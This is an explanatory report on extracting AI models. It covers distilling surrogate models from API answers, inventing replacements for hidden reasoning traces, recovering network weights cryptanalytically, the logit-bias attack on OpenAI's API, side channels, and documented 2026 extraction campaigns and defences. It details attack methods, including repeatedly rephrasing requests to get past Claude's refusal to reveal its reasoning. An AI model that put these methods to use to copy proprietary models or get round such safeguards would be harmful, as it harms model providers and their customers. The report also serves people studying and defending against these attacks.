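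A surrogate learns mostly what the copier asked about. Diao and colleagues note that copying one skill takes far fewer queries than copying general competence, which requires questions from every field. The target's answers also contain few examples of how to recover from the surrogate's own mistakes. If the surrogate goes wrong in the third line of a proof, it has to continue from a position that the target would rarely have reached. Reinforcement learning helps because the surrogate practises on its own attempts.

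**Missing reasoning traces.** Providers of the leading commercial models hide the full reasoning traces. When Jiang removed the working from the target's answers, the surrogate's score on MATH-500 fell from 67.8% to 31.4%. Its programming score didn't fall, because a finished program already contains most of the reasoning behind it. The surrogate was already a capable chat model, so some of the fall in maths probably occurred because training on bare answers taught it to stop working things out.

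Copiers can partly make up for hidden reasoning by inventing a replacement. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) targeted GPT-5.6-Luna, a closed model that returns answers without its reasoning. A second model wrote reasoning that could have led to each answer. A surrogate trained on the invented reasoning and the answers beat one trained on the answers alone by 8.9 points on GSM8K and 6.4 on MATH-500.

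Javaheri and colleagues had a weak model expand the reasoning summaries returned by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 into full-length traces. For Claude and GPT, they could compare these with the real hidden traces, which they had obtained through a flaw that they reported to the providers. After reinforcement learning, surrogates trained on the invented traces performed about as well as those trained on the real ones. Invented reasoning only has to contain steps that the surrogate can learn from, even if those steps differ from what the target actually did.

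### Style and ability

After Alpaca, several groups announced cheap open models that seemed to rival ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of the surrogates' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the surrogates improved little or not at all on tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge, and the raters hadn't noticed. The team concluded that open developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation.

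They were right about the models of the time, and part of the finding still holds. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) describes the training of a surrogate with under a billion parameters to summarise text. The researchers measured how much of the distance to the target it covered:

gap closed = (trained surrogate − untrained surrogate) / (target − untrained surrogate)

The surrogate closed 92% of the gap in summary length but only 12% of the gap in faithfulness to the source. These percentages are unreliable when the original gap is small, but the pattern matches the one from 2023, when surface features were also easier to copy than substance.

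Base models have improved greatly since then, as Gudibande and colleagues recommended, so training on the answers has more latent ability to bring out. The 2023 surrogates were trained mostly on finished replies, whereas reasoning traces include the intermediate steps. Developers now concentrate on maths and programming, where they can check answers automatically and a persuasive tone doesn't affect the score. They also use more data (the 4 billion tokens from R1 are over 25 times the largest set in the 2023 study), and many follow distillation with reinforcement learning. The claim that distillation copies only style is therefore out of date for reasoning and programming. It remains a fair warning about factual knowledge and about any comparison that relies on human first impressions.

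### The dispute over how much rival laboratories gain

Both sides accept that distillation works but disagree about how much of rival laboratories' progress, especially that of Chinese ones, comes from copying American models. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have world-class researchers but too little computing power, and have stayed close through loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a Washington think tank's report, also considers distillation important to Chinese AI development. Lambert, in an Interconnects reply to Anthropic's accusations, wouldn't call it "a crucial factor". *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls its effect "oversold".

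CNAS argues partly from the accused companies' behaviour. They compete in a ruthless market and have gone to great trouble to get at American models, which would be "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation didn't help them. This is good evidence that they gain something but poor evidence of how much, because queries are cheap compared with training runs. Developers with plenty of computing power also use distillation. Interconnects quotes Elon Musk's court testimony that his company xAI had "partly" distilled from OpenAI.

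CNAS also argues from volume, using an estimate of Lambert's. If each exchange that Anthropic reported contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the two largest of the three accused companies collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Divided equally among all three companies, that would be 50 to 133 billion tokens each, or 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion in R1's own fine-tuning data. CNAS writes that such a share exceeds R1's data "by orders of magnitude", but the difference is only about one order of magnitude. The shares were also far from equal. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contained 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's data. Lambert expects DeepSeek's share to have had a negligible effect, but accepts that the total could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training.

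The sceptics' best argument is that distillation can't replace reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, distillation mostly supplies the first round of fine-tuning, which uses roughly a million prompts and is followed by a great deal of other work. Reinforcement learning requires an enormous number of attempts by the model being trained, and another company's model can't make them for it. As developers spend more on this stage, distillation should account for a smaller share of the final performance. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that good open models can now replace closed ones for much of this work. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* describes distilled data as an efficient way to start a reasoning model, but says that losing it probably wouldn't hamper Chinese laboratories much.

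CNAS thinks the two stages reinforce each other, because a model with better fine-tuning solves more problems during reinforcement learning and so has more successes to learn from. In small-scale experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone, which supports this view. Greater use of reinforcement learning therefore doesn't by itself make distillation unimportant. CNAS also says that copiers can use American models to grade a surrogate's attempts. Lambert thinks this helps little, because such grading is messy and the strongest models are too expensive to use for it.

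Nobody has directly measured the gain from distillation. CNAS says a proper test would involve training a leading Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without it. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The most useful substitute is an estimate by Epoch AI, which suggests that distillation can reduce the computing power needed for a given level of broad ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold, which is roughly the advantage that leading American companies have. The estimate draws on the R1 surrogates, OpenAI's "mini" models, and Olmo 3, an open American model that outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch AI calls this evidence patchy, and Olmo 3's developers made other improvements besides distillation. In most of these cases, developers also distilled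 their own models or ones with visible traces, so someone copying a closed model from outside would probably save less.

Comparing finished models can't settle whether distillation is essential either. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Many of these open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the lag of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 93 days in early December. One would expect a short lag if distillation were essential, but also if Chinese engineers were simply good. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which treats distillation as a serious threat, concedes that benchmark results can't separate these two explanations. Chan, in testimony to a US House committee, lists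 distillation among the ways Chinese laboratories cope with scarce computing power, along with methods such as storing weights at lower precision.

The evidence best fits a middle position. Distillation probably saves a follower substantial time and computing power, especially when it enters a field where the target is far ahead, but the follower still needs a strong base model and its own reinforcement learning. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask instead how far behind Chinese models would be if American companies slowed down. They single out distillation because its influence is "plausibly significant" and it may be easier to fix than other sources of Chinese progress.

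An effective crackdown on distillation would be the closest thing to an experiment, because Chinese developers should fall further behind if they depend on it. So far, they can still get model outputs to train on. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many Chinese developers switched to Gemini when Anthropic and OpenAI made copying harder.

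## Calculating parameters and design from answers and side channels

A surrogate trained on answers behaves like the target but has different weights. Sometimes a copier can instead calculate the target's own weights, or facts about its design, by treating each answer as an equation. This takes only school algebra for the simplest models but becomes much harder as models grow.

### Solving for a simple model

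Logistic regression is a common model for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total *t* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + *e*^−*t*). Suppose a lender's model has two inputs, income *x*₁ and debt *x*₂, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The copier doesn't know the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ or the constant *b*. But the formula works in reverse, so each probability *p* that the lender returns gives the copier a linear equation:

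*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Three queries are enough.

| Income | Debt | Probability returned | ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 26.89% | −1 | *b* = −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 73.11% | 1 | *w*₁ + *b* = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.80% | −4 | *w*₂ + *b* = −4 |

The constant is therefore −1 and the weights are 2 and −3. For an applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 1, the copier can calculate a total of −2 and a probability of 11.9% without asking the lender.

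A model with *d* inputs has *d* weights and one constant, so *d* + 1 queries are enough, as long as each gives an independent equation. Tramèr and colleagues copied a range of such models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. At Google's prices at the time, each copy would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the owner used for training.

With more than two classes, the model has a set of weights for each class. The digit-recognition model on Amazon that took 650 queries had 64 inputs and ten classes, which makes 10 × 65 = 650 unknowns, or one query for each. These equations have no direct solution, so the team used a program that adjusts the unknowns until they fit the answers. The same approach was less exact on a small neural network with 2,225 unknowns, where one query per unknown gave 98.7% agreement with the target on test data and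 five gave 99.96%.

Decision trees need a different method because they sort inputs through a series of questions ("is income above £30,000?"), so their outputs change in jumps rather than smoothly. The team noticed that they could often tell from the confidence score which path an input had taken through the tree. They changed one value in the input at a time until the score changed, which revealed the cutoff in each question. They used 1,150 queries to make an exact copy of a credit-scoring tree on BigML, a prediction service.

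### Finding the kinks in a neural network

Many neural networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and replace a negative total with zero, a rule known as ReLU. As long as no unit switches between zero and a positive value, the network's output changes at a constant rate as the input changes. When a unit switches, the rate changes suddenly, which creates a kink in a graph of the output. An extractor can find these kinks and use them to work out the weights.

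Take a network whose only unit computes max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 4) and whose output is three times the result. To measure the bend at a point *x*, the copier takes a small step δ in opposite directions and calculates

bend = *f*(*x* + δ) + *f*(*x* − δ) − 2*f*(*x*)

The bend is zero wherever the network is straight. At a kink, a step of size *s* along the first input gives a bend of 6*s*, and the same step along the second gives 3*s*, so the first weight is twice the size of the second. Stepping along both inputs at once gives a bend of 3*s*. It would be 9*s* if the weights had the same sign, so their signs must be opposite.

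The copier now knows that the weights are proportional to either (2, −1) or (−2, 1), because the bend looks the same whichever side of the kink the unit is active on. Choosing between them takes a separate step called sign recovery. The position of the kink then gives the constant. The copier can't separate the unit's own weights from the factor of three that multiplies its output, but doesn't need to for a functionally equivalent copy.

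To find kinks, the copier compares the slope at two points. If the slopes differ, a kink lies between the points, and the copier can locate it by repeatedly halving the interval. Once the copier knows the first layer, it can calculate that layer's output for any input and attack the second layer in the same way. Small errors carry over from each layer to the next, which is one reason deeper networks are harder to copy.

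Jagielski and colleagues used kinks to copy two-layer networks. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov extended the method to networks with more layers, arguing that the task resembles breaking a cipher, with the weights as the secret key. They used about 230,000 queries to recover a network with three hidden layers and about 1,150 parameters to within a hundred-millionth of the true values, according to a comparison in *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026). They also recovered a network with about 100,000 parameters but only one hidden layer. But their method found signs by trying every combination, which takes exponentially longer as layers get wider. Another team removed that obstacle in 2024.

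Researchers have since extracted parameters from deeper networks and new designs, though the networks are still small. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports recovering almost all the weights of networks with eight layers of eight units each, while earlier methods could barely recover the first three layers. The copy was very accurate, but only on 73% of the input space.

Chen and colleagues attacked image networks that use max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Pooling hides many of the ordinary kinks but creates new ones where two values in a patch tie for the largest, and the team found they could recover the weights more efficiently from these. With roughly 210 million queries, they recovered a version of LeNet-5, a digit-reading network from the 1990s, cut down to about 11,000 parameters. On a full-sized version with about 60,000 parameters, they recovered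 all the image-processing layers and 93% of the weights in the next layer.

Most of these attacks assume the copier already knows the network's layout. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, show that image networks can be copied without this knowledge. A unit that takes input from a 5-by-5 patch of pixels has weights for those 25 pixels and zeros everywhere else, so the pattern of zeros in the recovered weights reveals the patch size. Other patterns reveal how far the patch moves at each step and what kind of pooling follows. The team recovered the layout of every network they tested, almost entirely from queries that the weight recovery needed anyway, so keeping a small network's design secret is weak protection.

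### Working from labels alone

All these attacks use the network's numerical scores, except the label-based attacks that Liu and colleagues also tested. A service that returns only a label reveals far less. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extraction meets Distillation* that a label from ten classes carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information.

The copier can still find kinks, because the boundary between two labels bends wherever it crosses a point where a unit switches. The copier starts with two inputs that get different labels, such as a "3" and an "8", and repeatedly halves the distance between them until it reaches the boundary. It then follows the boundary, looking for bends. One bend generally isn't enough to determine a unit's weights, but several bends from the same unit can determine them, except for the sign.

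*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) describes the first complete attack of this kind on deep networks trained on real data. Earlier demonstrations either relied on looking inside the target for some steps or used an artificial network. The targets had four or six hidden layers of 16 units and classified small pictures of digits or clothing. Each copy agreed with its target on more than 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs, which is only indirect evidence of how well the copies would agree on real pictures.

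The researchers' main advance was a more efficient way to find signs. The older method follows the boundary from each bend and measures how soon another unit switches, which takes 100 to 1,000 bends per unit. The new method reuses bends that the copier has already collected. On a network with five layers of 128 units, it got 506 of 510 signs right with 50 bends per unit, although the researchers supplied the exact values of the other parameters in that test.

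Depth is an even bigger problem with labels than with scores. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), by the same team, points out that some units are almost always active. These units rarely switch, so the copier rarely sees their kinks, and the search can become exponentially longer with depth. The team partly solves this by working out the missing weights from kinks in the following layer.

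Biswas and colleagues had much less success with larger images, even though they gave their attack access to the target's internal values. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their two copies agreed with the targets only 56% and 58% of the time. Their work also shows why agreement is poor evidence of recovered weights. In one comparison, the attack recovered signs less accurately without access to the target's weights, but the finished copy still agreed closely with the target because later training on labels made up for the errors.

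### A defence built into training

These attacks rely on telling one unit from another. NC State's *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI* describes a 2025 defence by Ashley Kurian and Aydin Aysu of North Carolina State University that makes this harder. The owner trains the network with a modified loss:

loss = usual loss + penalty for differences between the weights of units in the same layer

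Training then produces similar units, which an attacker struggles to tell apart. The owner can apply the penalty to only the first layer or to several layers, and the finished network runs no slower. In the tests, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point and sometimes improved. Attacks that had succeeded on unprotected networks in between 14 minutes and four hours ran for days on the protected ones without success.

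That is a good result against the attacks that existed in 2025, but it doesn't prove that better ones would fail. Aysu expects people to find ways around the defence eventually. The owner also has to retrain the model. The defence has no obvious effect on distillation, which needs only good answers and doesn't require identifying individual units. Aysu says such attacks "are already happening", but the announcement gives no example.

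### Counting the dimensions of a language model

Kinks are of little use against a hosted language model because its inputs are tokens, which a copier can't change by tiny amounts. Carlini and colleagues instead started from the output. The last step in a language model multiplies a list of internal numbers, the hidden state, by a table of weights to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The hidden state may have a few thousand numbers, while the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, so the logits can vary in only a few thousand independent ways.

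Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five words and a hidden state of two numbers, *h*₁ and *h*₂. The second column shows how the model's last layer computes the logits.

| Word | Logit | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | *h*₁ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| dog | *h*₂ | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| fish | *h*₁ + *h*₂ | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| bird | 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ | 3 | −1 | 7 |
| sun | −*h*₁ + 3*h*₂ | 1 | 8 | −6 |

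The copier sees only the last three columns. The answers to prompts A and B are independent, since neither is a multiple of the other. But the answer to prompt C is exactly twice A minus B in all five rows. Every further answer will also be a combination of A and B, because the hidden state has only two numbers. The copier concludes that the hidden dimension is two.

With a real model, the copier collects more logit vectors than the suspected dimension and counts how many are independent. Rounding errors make every vector appear independent, so the copier uses a standard calculation, singular value decomposition, to measure how much the vectors vary in each independent direction. These values drop sharply after the last real direction, and the number of values before the drop is the estimated dimension. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the method gave 2,047.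 For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 dimensions.

The same vectors also reveal the last layer, though not uniquely. In the toy case, the copier knows the plane in which all the answers lie but not which two directions in that plane the model uses as *h*₁ and *h*₂, so infinitely many tables of weights are possible. Owners often store each weight in only four or eight bits, which limits the values it can take. In principle, just one of the possible tables might fit those limits, but finding it is a very hard computational problem in general.

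### Getting the logits out of an API

OpenAI's API gave only the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, not full logits. But it also had a "logit bias" setting, which let customers add a number to the logit of any token they chose. Customers use it to encourage or forbid particular words. The copier adds a large bias *B* to four unlikely tokens, which pushes them into the top five beside the token that was already likeliest. For each one,

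logit of the token − logit of the likeliest token = difference in their log-probabilities − *B*

Repeating this with four new tokens at a time gives the whole vector, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities.

The attack on the last layer took fewer than 20 million very short queries and $4 for OpenAI's ada model, and fewer than 40 million queries and $12 for babbage. The team estimated that extracting the same layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for another, but didn't do so, to protect the weights. OpenAI confirmed that the hidden dimensions the team had calculated were right and asked it not to publish the one for gpt-3.5-turbo. Matthew Finlayson and colleagues, who discovered the same weakness independently in 2024, published an estimate of about 4,096 for that model.

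OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs in ways that resembled the team's proposals. One proposal was to refuse requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. The attack still works, because an attacker with logit bias alone can raise a token's bias until the model picks that token, and the bias needed equals the gap between that token's logit and the highest one. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit. Removing logit bias would stop all the attacks the team tested, but honest customers would lose a useful feature. Replacing it with a list of forbidden words would preserve part of that feature.

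The practical damage was small, because the last layer is a minor part of the model and the team saw no immediate use for it. They also saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before it, because the calculations there are no longer linear.

### Measuring the chip

A copier who can get close to the hardware can also measure a chip's power use and electromagnetic field, which change slightly with every calculation.

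Kurian, Aysu and two colleagues extracted the design of models running on a Google Edge TPU, a small chip used in devices such as cameras. In their TPUXtract attack (2025), they held a probe near the chip and recorded its electromagnetic field while it ran a model. They then ran many candidate first layers on a chip of their own, kept the one whose recording matched best, and went on to the second layer. They identified the type, size and settings of the layers with 99.91% accuracy. The attack requires physical access to the device and reveals the design but not the weights. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) combined electromagnetic and timing measurements to tell designs apart on a different kind of chip. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) looks at how to protect Edge TPUs.

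Getting the weights from such measurements is much harder. The usual method, correlation power analysis, comes from code-breaking. A chip's power use depends partly on how many of the bits it handles are ones. Suppose the chip multiplies a secret weight by a known input of 3. A weight of 2 gives 6, which is 110 in binary and has two ones, while a weight of 5 gives 15, which is 1111 and has four. The attacker predicts the power use for every possible weight over many inputs and keeps the weight whose predictions best match the measurements.

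In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements. Such an attacker needs fewer than ten measurements to recover the key of AES, the standard cipher. Recovering a working approximation of an image network took 5,000 measurements for eight layers and 20,000 for eleven, and even 200,000 weren't enough for ResNet-18, a common network that the researchers count as having 21 layers. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million measurements.

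Rounding is one reason exact weights are hard to recover. In 16-bit arithmetic the next number after 8 is about 8.008, so adding either 0.001 or 0.003 to 8 gives 8, and the attacker can't tell which weight the chip used. Another reason is that data becomes less varied as it passes through a network, which leaves fewer differences to measure in deeper layers. Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from such a device. But their results show that an attacker who only wants similar predictions needs far fewer measurements than one who wants the exact weights.

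### Models inside phone apps

Copiers often don't need side channels on phones, because a company that puts a model in an app gives every user the weights file. In 2021, Zhichuang Sun and colleagues found that 41% of the Android apps they identified as using machine learning didn't protect their models at all, so anyone could take the file from the app package. They also extracted the models from 66% of the apps that did use protection, mostly because a phone has to decrypt a model in memory before running it. This is file theft rather than calculation from answers, and it gives the attacker the exact weights. A small model in an app is therefore usually much more exposed than the same model behind an API.

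### Timing and traffic from hosted models

An outsider can time a model's replies without physical access to the chip it runs on. In 2025 Chenchen Gu and colleagues used reply times to work out part of the design of an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for search. Providers often save the work done on a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way, which makes the second reply faster. This reuse is possible only if the model processes each word using the words before it and not those after it. The faster replies therefore showed that the OpenAI model had this design, which the company had not made public. Anyone with an ordinary account can carry out the attack, but it reveals only one general fact about the architecture.

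An attacker who can run a program on the same server as the model can learn more. Carlini and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which such an attacker recovered the sizes of all the hidden layers. This works only if the provider lets strangers run programs on the model's hardware, which a careful operator can avoid.

Traffic patterns mostly threaten customers' privacy. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers described Whisper Leak, an attack in which an eavesdropper who can observe a customer's connection to a chatbot uses the size and timing of encrypted packets to guess the topic of the conversation. The attack doesn't reveal the model's weights.

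### Why a frontier model is still out of reach

In 2024 Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons why the kink-based attacks didn't work on production language models. The models take tokens as inputs, don't use ReLU, contain components that the attacks couldn't handle, are much larger, and return numbers with limited precision. Researchers have since made progress on three of these obstacles.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes the result. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how to recover attention weights in a simplified setting and says the results have no immediate implications. In December, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and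 Dong, 2026) went much further and recovered an entire block with just over a million parameters. The attack used less than half a query per parameter and worked with a modern alternative to ReLU. It also worked at the 16-bit precision common in real models, where the copy's output was within 1% of the target's.

But the block was synthetic, and the attacker knew its design, could feed it any numbers and could read all 256 numbers of its output. A customer of a hosted model doesn't know the design, can send only tokens, and sees only text that has passed through every block in the stack. Zheng and colleagues mention another November 2026 attack that handles several layers, but its targets were small and it needed extremely precise arithmetic and access to internal outputs.

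Scale is another obstacle, because a model with a trillion parameters is about a million times larger than the recovered block. Even at a quarter of a query per parameter, copying it would take 250 billion queries, over 15,000 times the total in all the campaigns Anthropic reported. Each query would also have to return a full list of precise numbers.

Text carries much less information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 16.6 bits, so specifying a trillion arbitrary one-byte weights would take at least 480 billion tokens. The campaigns against Anthropic may have collected 150 to 400 billion, which is close enough that the amount of data needed doesn't by itself rule out exact recovery. The greater difficulty is that nobody knows how to choose prompts that make every token so informative, or how to solve the resulting equations for weights across dozens of layers.

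Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered a network of about 100,000 parameters in 2020, and Zheng and colleagues recovered a block of about a million in 2026, a tenfold increase in six years. Both attacks needed far more access than customers of hosted models have. But Zheng and colleagues disclose that AI contributed substantially to their work, so progress may speed up. For now, exact recovery threatens small models with numerical outputs, such as credit scores and simple image classifiers, and models on devices that an attacker can hold. Someone who wants the abilities of a frontier model can get much further by training another model on its answers.

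## What the documented extraction campaigns looked like

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all disclosed extraction campaigns in 2026. The copiers collected answers and reasoning, and none of the three companies reported an attempt to calculate a model's weights. Almost everything the public knows about the campaigns comes from the targeted companies, which can't see what happens to the answers afterwards.

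### The February disclosures

Google published first, on 12 February. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini write out its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. The prompts covered a wide variety of tasks, and Google inferred that the copiers wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It did not say how many accounts were involved or who was behind them. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes the publication as a self-assessment that presents Google as "the victim and the hero". Every company disclosure that followed calls for the same caution, because each is also the company's own account.

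Eleven days later, Anthropic named three Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Of the 16 million exchanges it reported, about 13 million came from MiniMax, 3.4 million from Moonshot and 150,000 from DeepSeek.

The companies targeted somewhat different capabilities. MiniMax focused on programming and software tool use. Moonshot targeted those areas as well as data analysis and computer vision, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which can provide the reward signal for reinforcement learning. It also asked for inoffensive versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

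Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic then launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. That suggests one organisation was directing the accounts, since thousands of unrelated customers would be unlikely to switch together so quickly.

### Much larger campaigns by the summer

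Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of model extraction in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) and gave exchange counts for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
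| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. DeepSeek's figure is now 12.1 million, 80 times its earlier one, which weakens Nathan Lambert's argument that its campaign was too small to matter. At his estimate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's exchanges would hold 120 to 300 billion tokens, compared with the 6.4 billion it used to fine-tune R1.

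But many of these exchanges probably never became training data, and nobody outside the accused companies knows how many. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Any that it didn't save were closer to unauthorised resale than to extraction. Anthropic also attributes more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, and says Zhipu used most of them to clean up material it had already collected.

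The forwarding also harmed the customers. Anthropic found live passwords for a Russian government database in the requests from DeepSeek, and internal code and login details from several large Chinese companies in those from Moonshot. Forwarded requests are especially hard for a provider to identify as extraction because people wrote them while doing real work.

Some companies could obtain Claude's outputs without querying it. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had got them from intermediaries that log their customers' traffic. In such a case, the model's provider can at best detect the intermediary.

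Anthropic says MiniMax went further and set up its own reseller through a shell company. Anthropic infers the reseller's purpose partly from its selection, which includes only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and no Chinese ones. That is weak evidence, because customers in China can buy Chinese models directly and would go to a reseller for the ones they can't get. The hidden ownership is more suspicious, but Anthropic doesn't name the reseller, so outsiders can't check who owns it.

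Johnson reports that OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it saw 16,000 prompts from more than 4,000 users that fitted an extraction pattern. By 28 July, when it says it fully stopped the operation, it had counted over 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI isn't sure that all of them belonged to one campaign, but it attributes a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot.

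The copiers OpenAI stopped wanted its models' hidden reasoning, and Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of extracting Claude's reasoning in much the same way. Anthropic also describes a company that tested more than 12,000 requests, each phrased differently, to get Claude to reveal its reasoning. Claude's defences rejected the vast majority, but the company used the few phrasings that worked in a larger campaign. A defence that blocks nearly every attempt can still fail, because a copier can cheaply test thousands of approaches and then repeat one that works.

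### What the numbers do to limits on each account

Many providers limit how much each account can use. Dividing the reported traffic by the number of accounts shows how much such a limit would have helped.

| Campaign | Exchanges or prompts | Accounts or users | Average each | Average each per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February total | 16 million | 24,000 | 667 | period not given |
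| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 857 | 857 |
| Zhipu, 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | 2,823 | 282 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 267 | 13 |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests, 10 days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |
| OpenAI, 24–25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 2 |

A limit of 100 queries a day per account would have forced Alibaba and Zhipu to find more accounts. It wouldn't have affected the average account in the other three campaigns with daily figures. Halving the traffic OpenAI saw on 24 and 25 July would have required a limit of about one prompt a day, which no paying customer would accept.

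The averages are rough. The February total combines three companies that worked in different ways, and Moonshot's few hundred accounts must have averaged far more than 667 exchanges each. OpenAI counted only the prompts that fitted the extraction pattern, so its suspicious users may have sent others too. Even 857 exchanges in a day doesn't prove extraction, because a programmer's AI agent may query the model hundreds of times during one long task. A limit of 100 a day would also hurt some honest customers.

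A copier can get around a limit by using more accounts:

accounts needed = queries wanted / (daily limit × days)

Suppose a copier wants 16 million answers in 90 days. If each account is limited to 100 queries a day, the copier needs about 1,800 accounts. If the provider cuts the limit to 20, which many office workers would exceed, the copier needs about 8,900. Both are well below the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic found in February.

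A limit on each account therefore raises the copier's costs but doesn't cap how much the copier can take. The increase depends on how hard it is to get accounts, which has been easy so far. According to Anthropic, copiers mostly go through resellers, which create thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, or use other companies' stolen API keys. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had been using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group.

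Anthropic now requires some suspicious customers to prove their identity, which should make each account more expensive to replace. Bans can do the same if they are quick and cover whole networks of accounts. 新智元 reports that OpenAI's bans rose sharply in the summer of 2026, and that the company says it wants copiers to get less data at a higher cost. A provider could also set one limit for a group of linked accounts. This would be much harder to get around, but the provider would first have to work out which accounts are linked.

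### The American government's accusations

The White House made its first formal accusation on 23 April 2026, in a memorandum from its Office of Science and Technology Policy. In the memorandum, which CNAS (2026) identifies as National Security and Technology Memorandum 4, the office blamed "industrial-scale" campaigns on foreign organisations, mostly in China. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that President Trump was then preparing to visit Beijing, where he was expected to seek economic concessions.

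The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI followed in September. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and the agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing. Anthropic's September report names all of them except StepFun, and it also accuses Xiaomi and SenseTime, which aren't on the agencies' list.

The agencies make three recommendations to American AI companies:

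1. Look for suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, including usage that doesn't fit the customer's subscription.
2. Subtly alter the answers sent to suspected copiers, so that they gain less from them.
3. Compare records with other model providers, cloud platforms and resellers.

Altering answers has an obvious cost, since a customer whom the provider wrongly suspects would get worse answers without knowing it.

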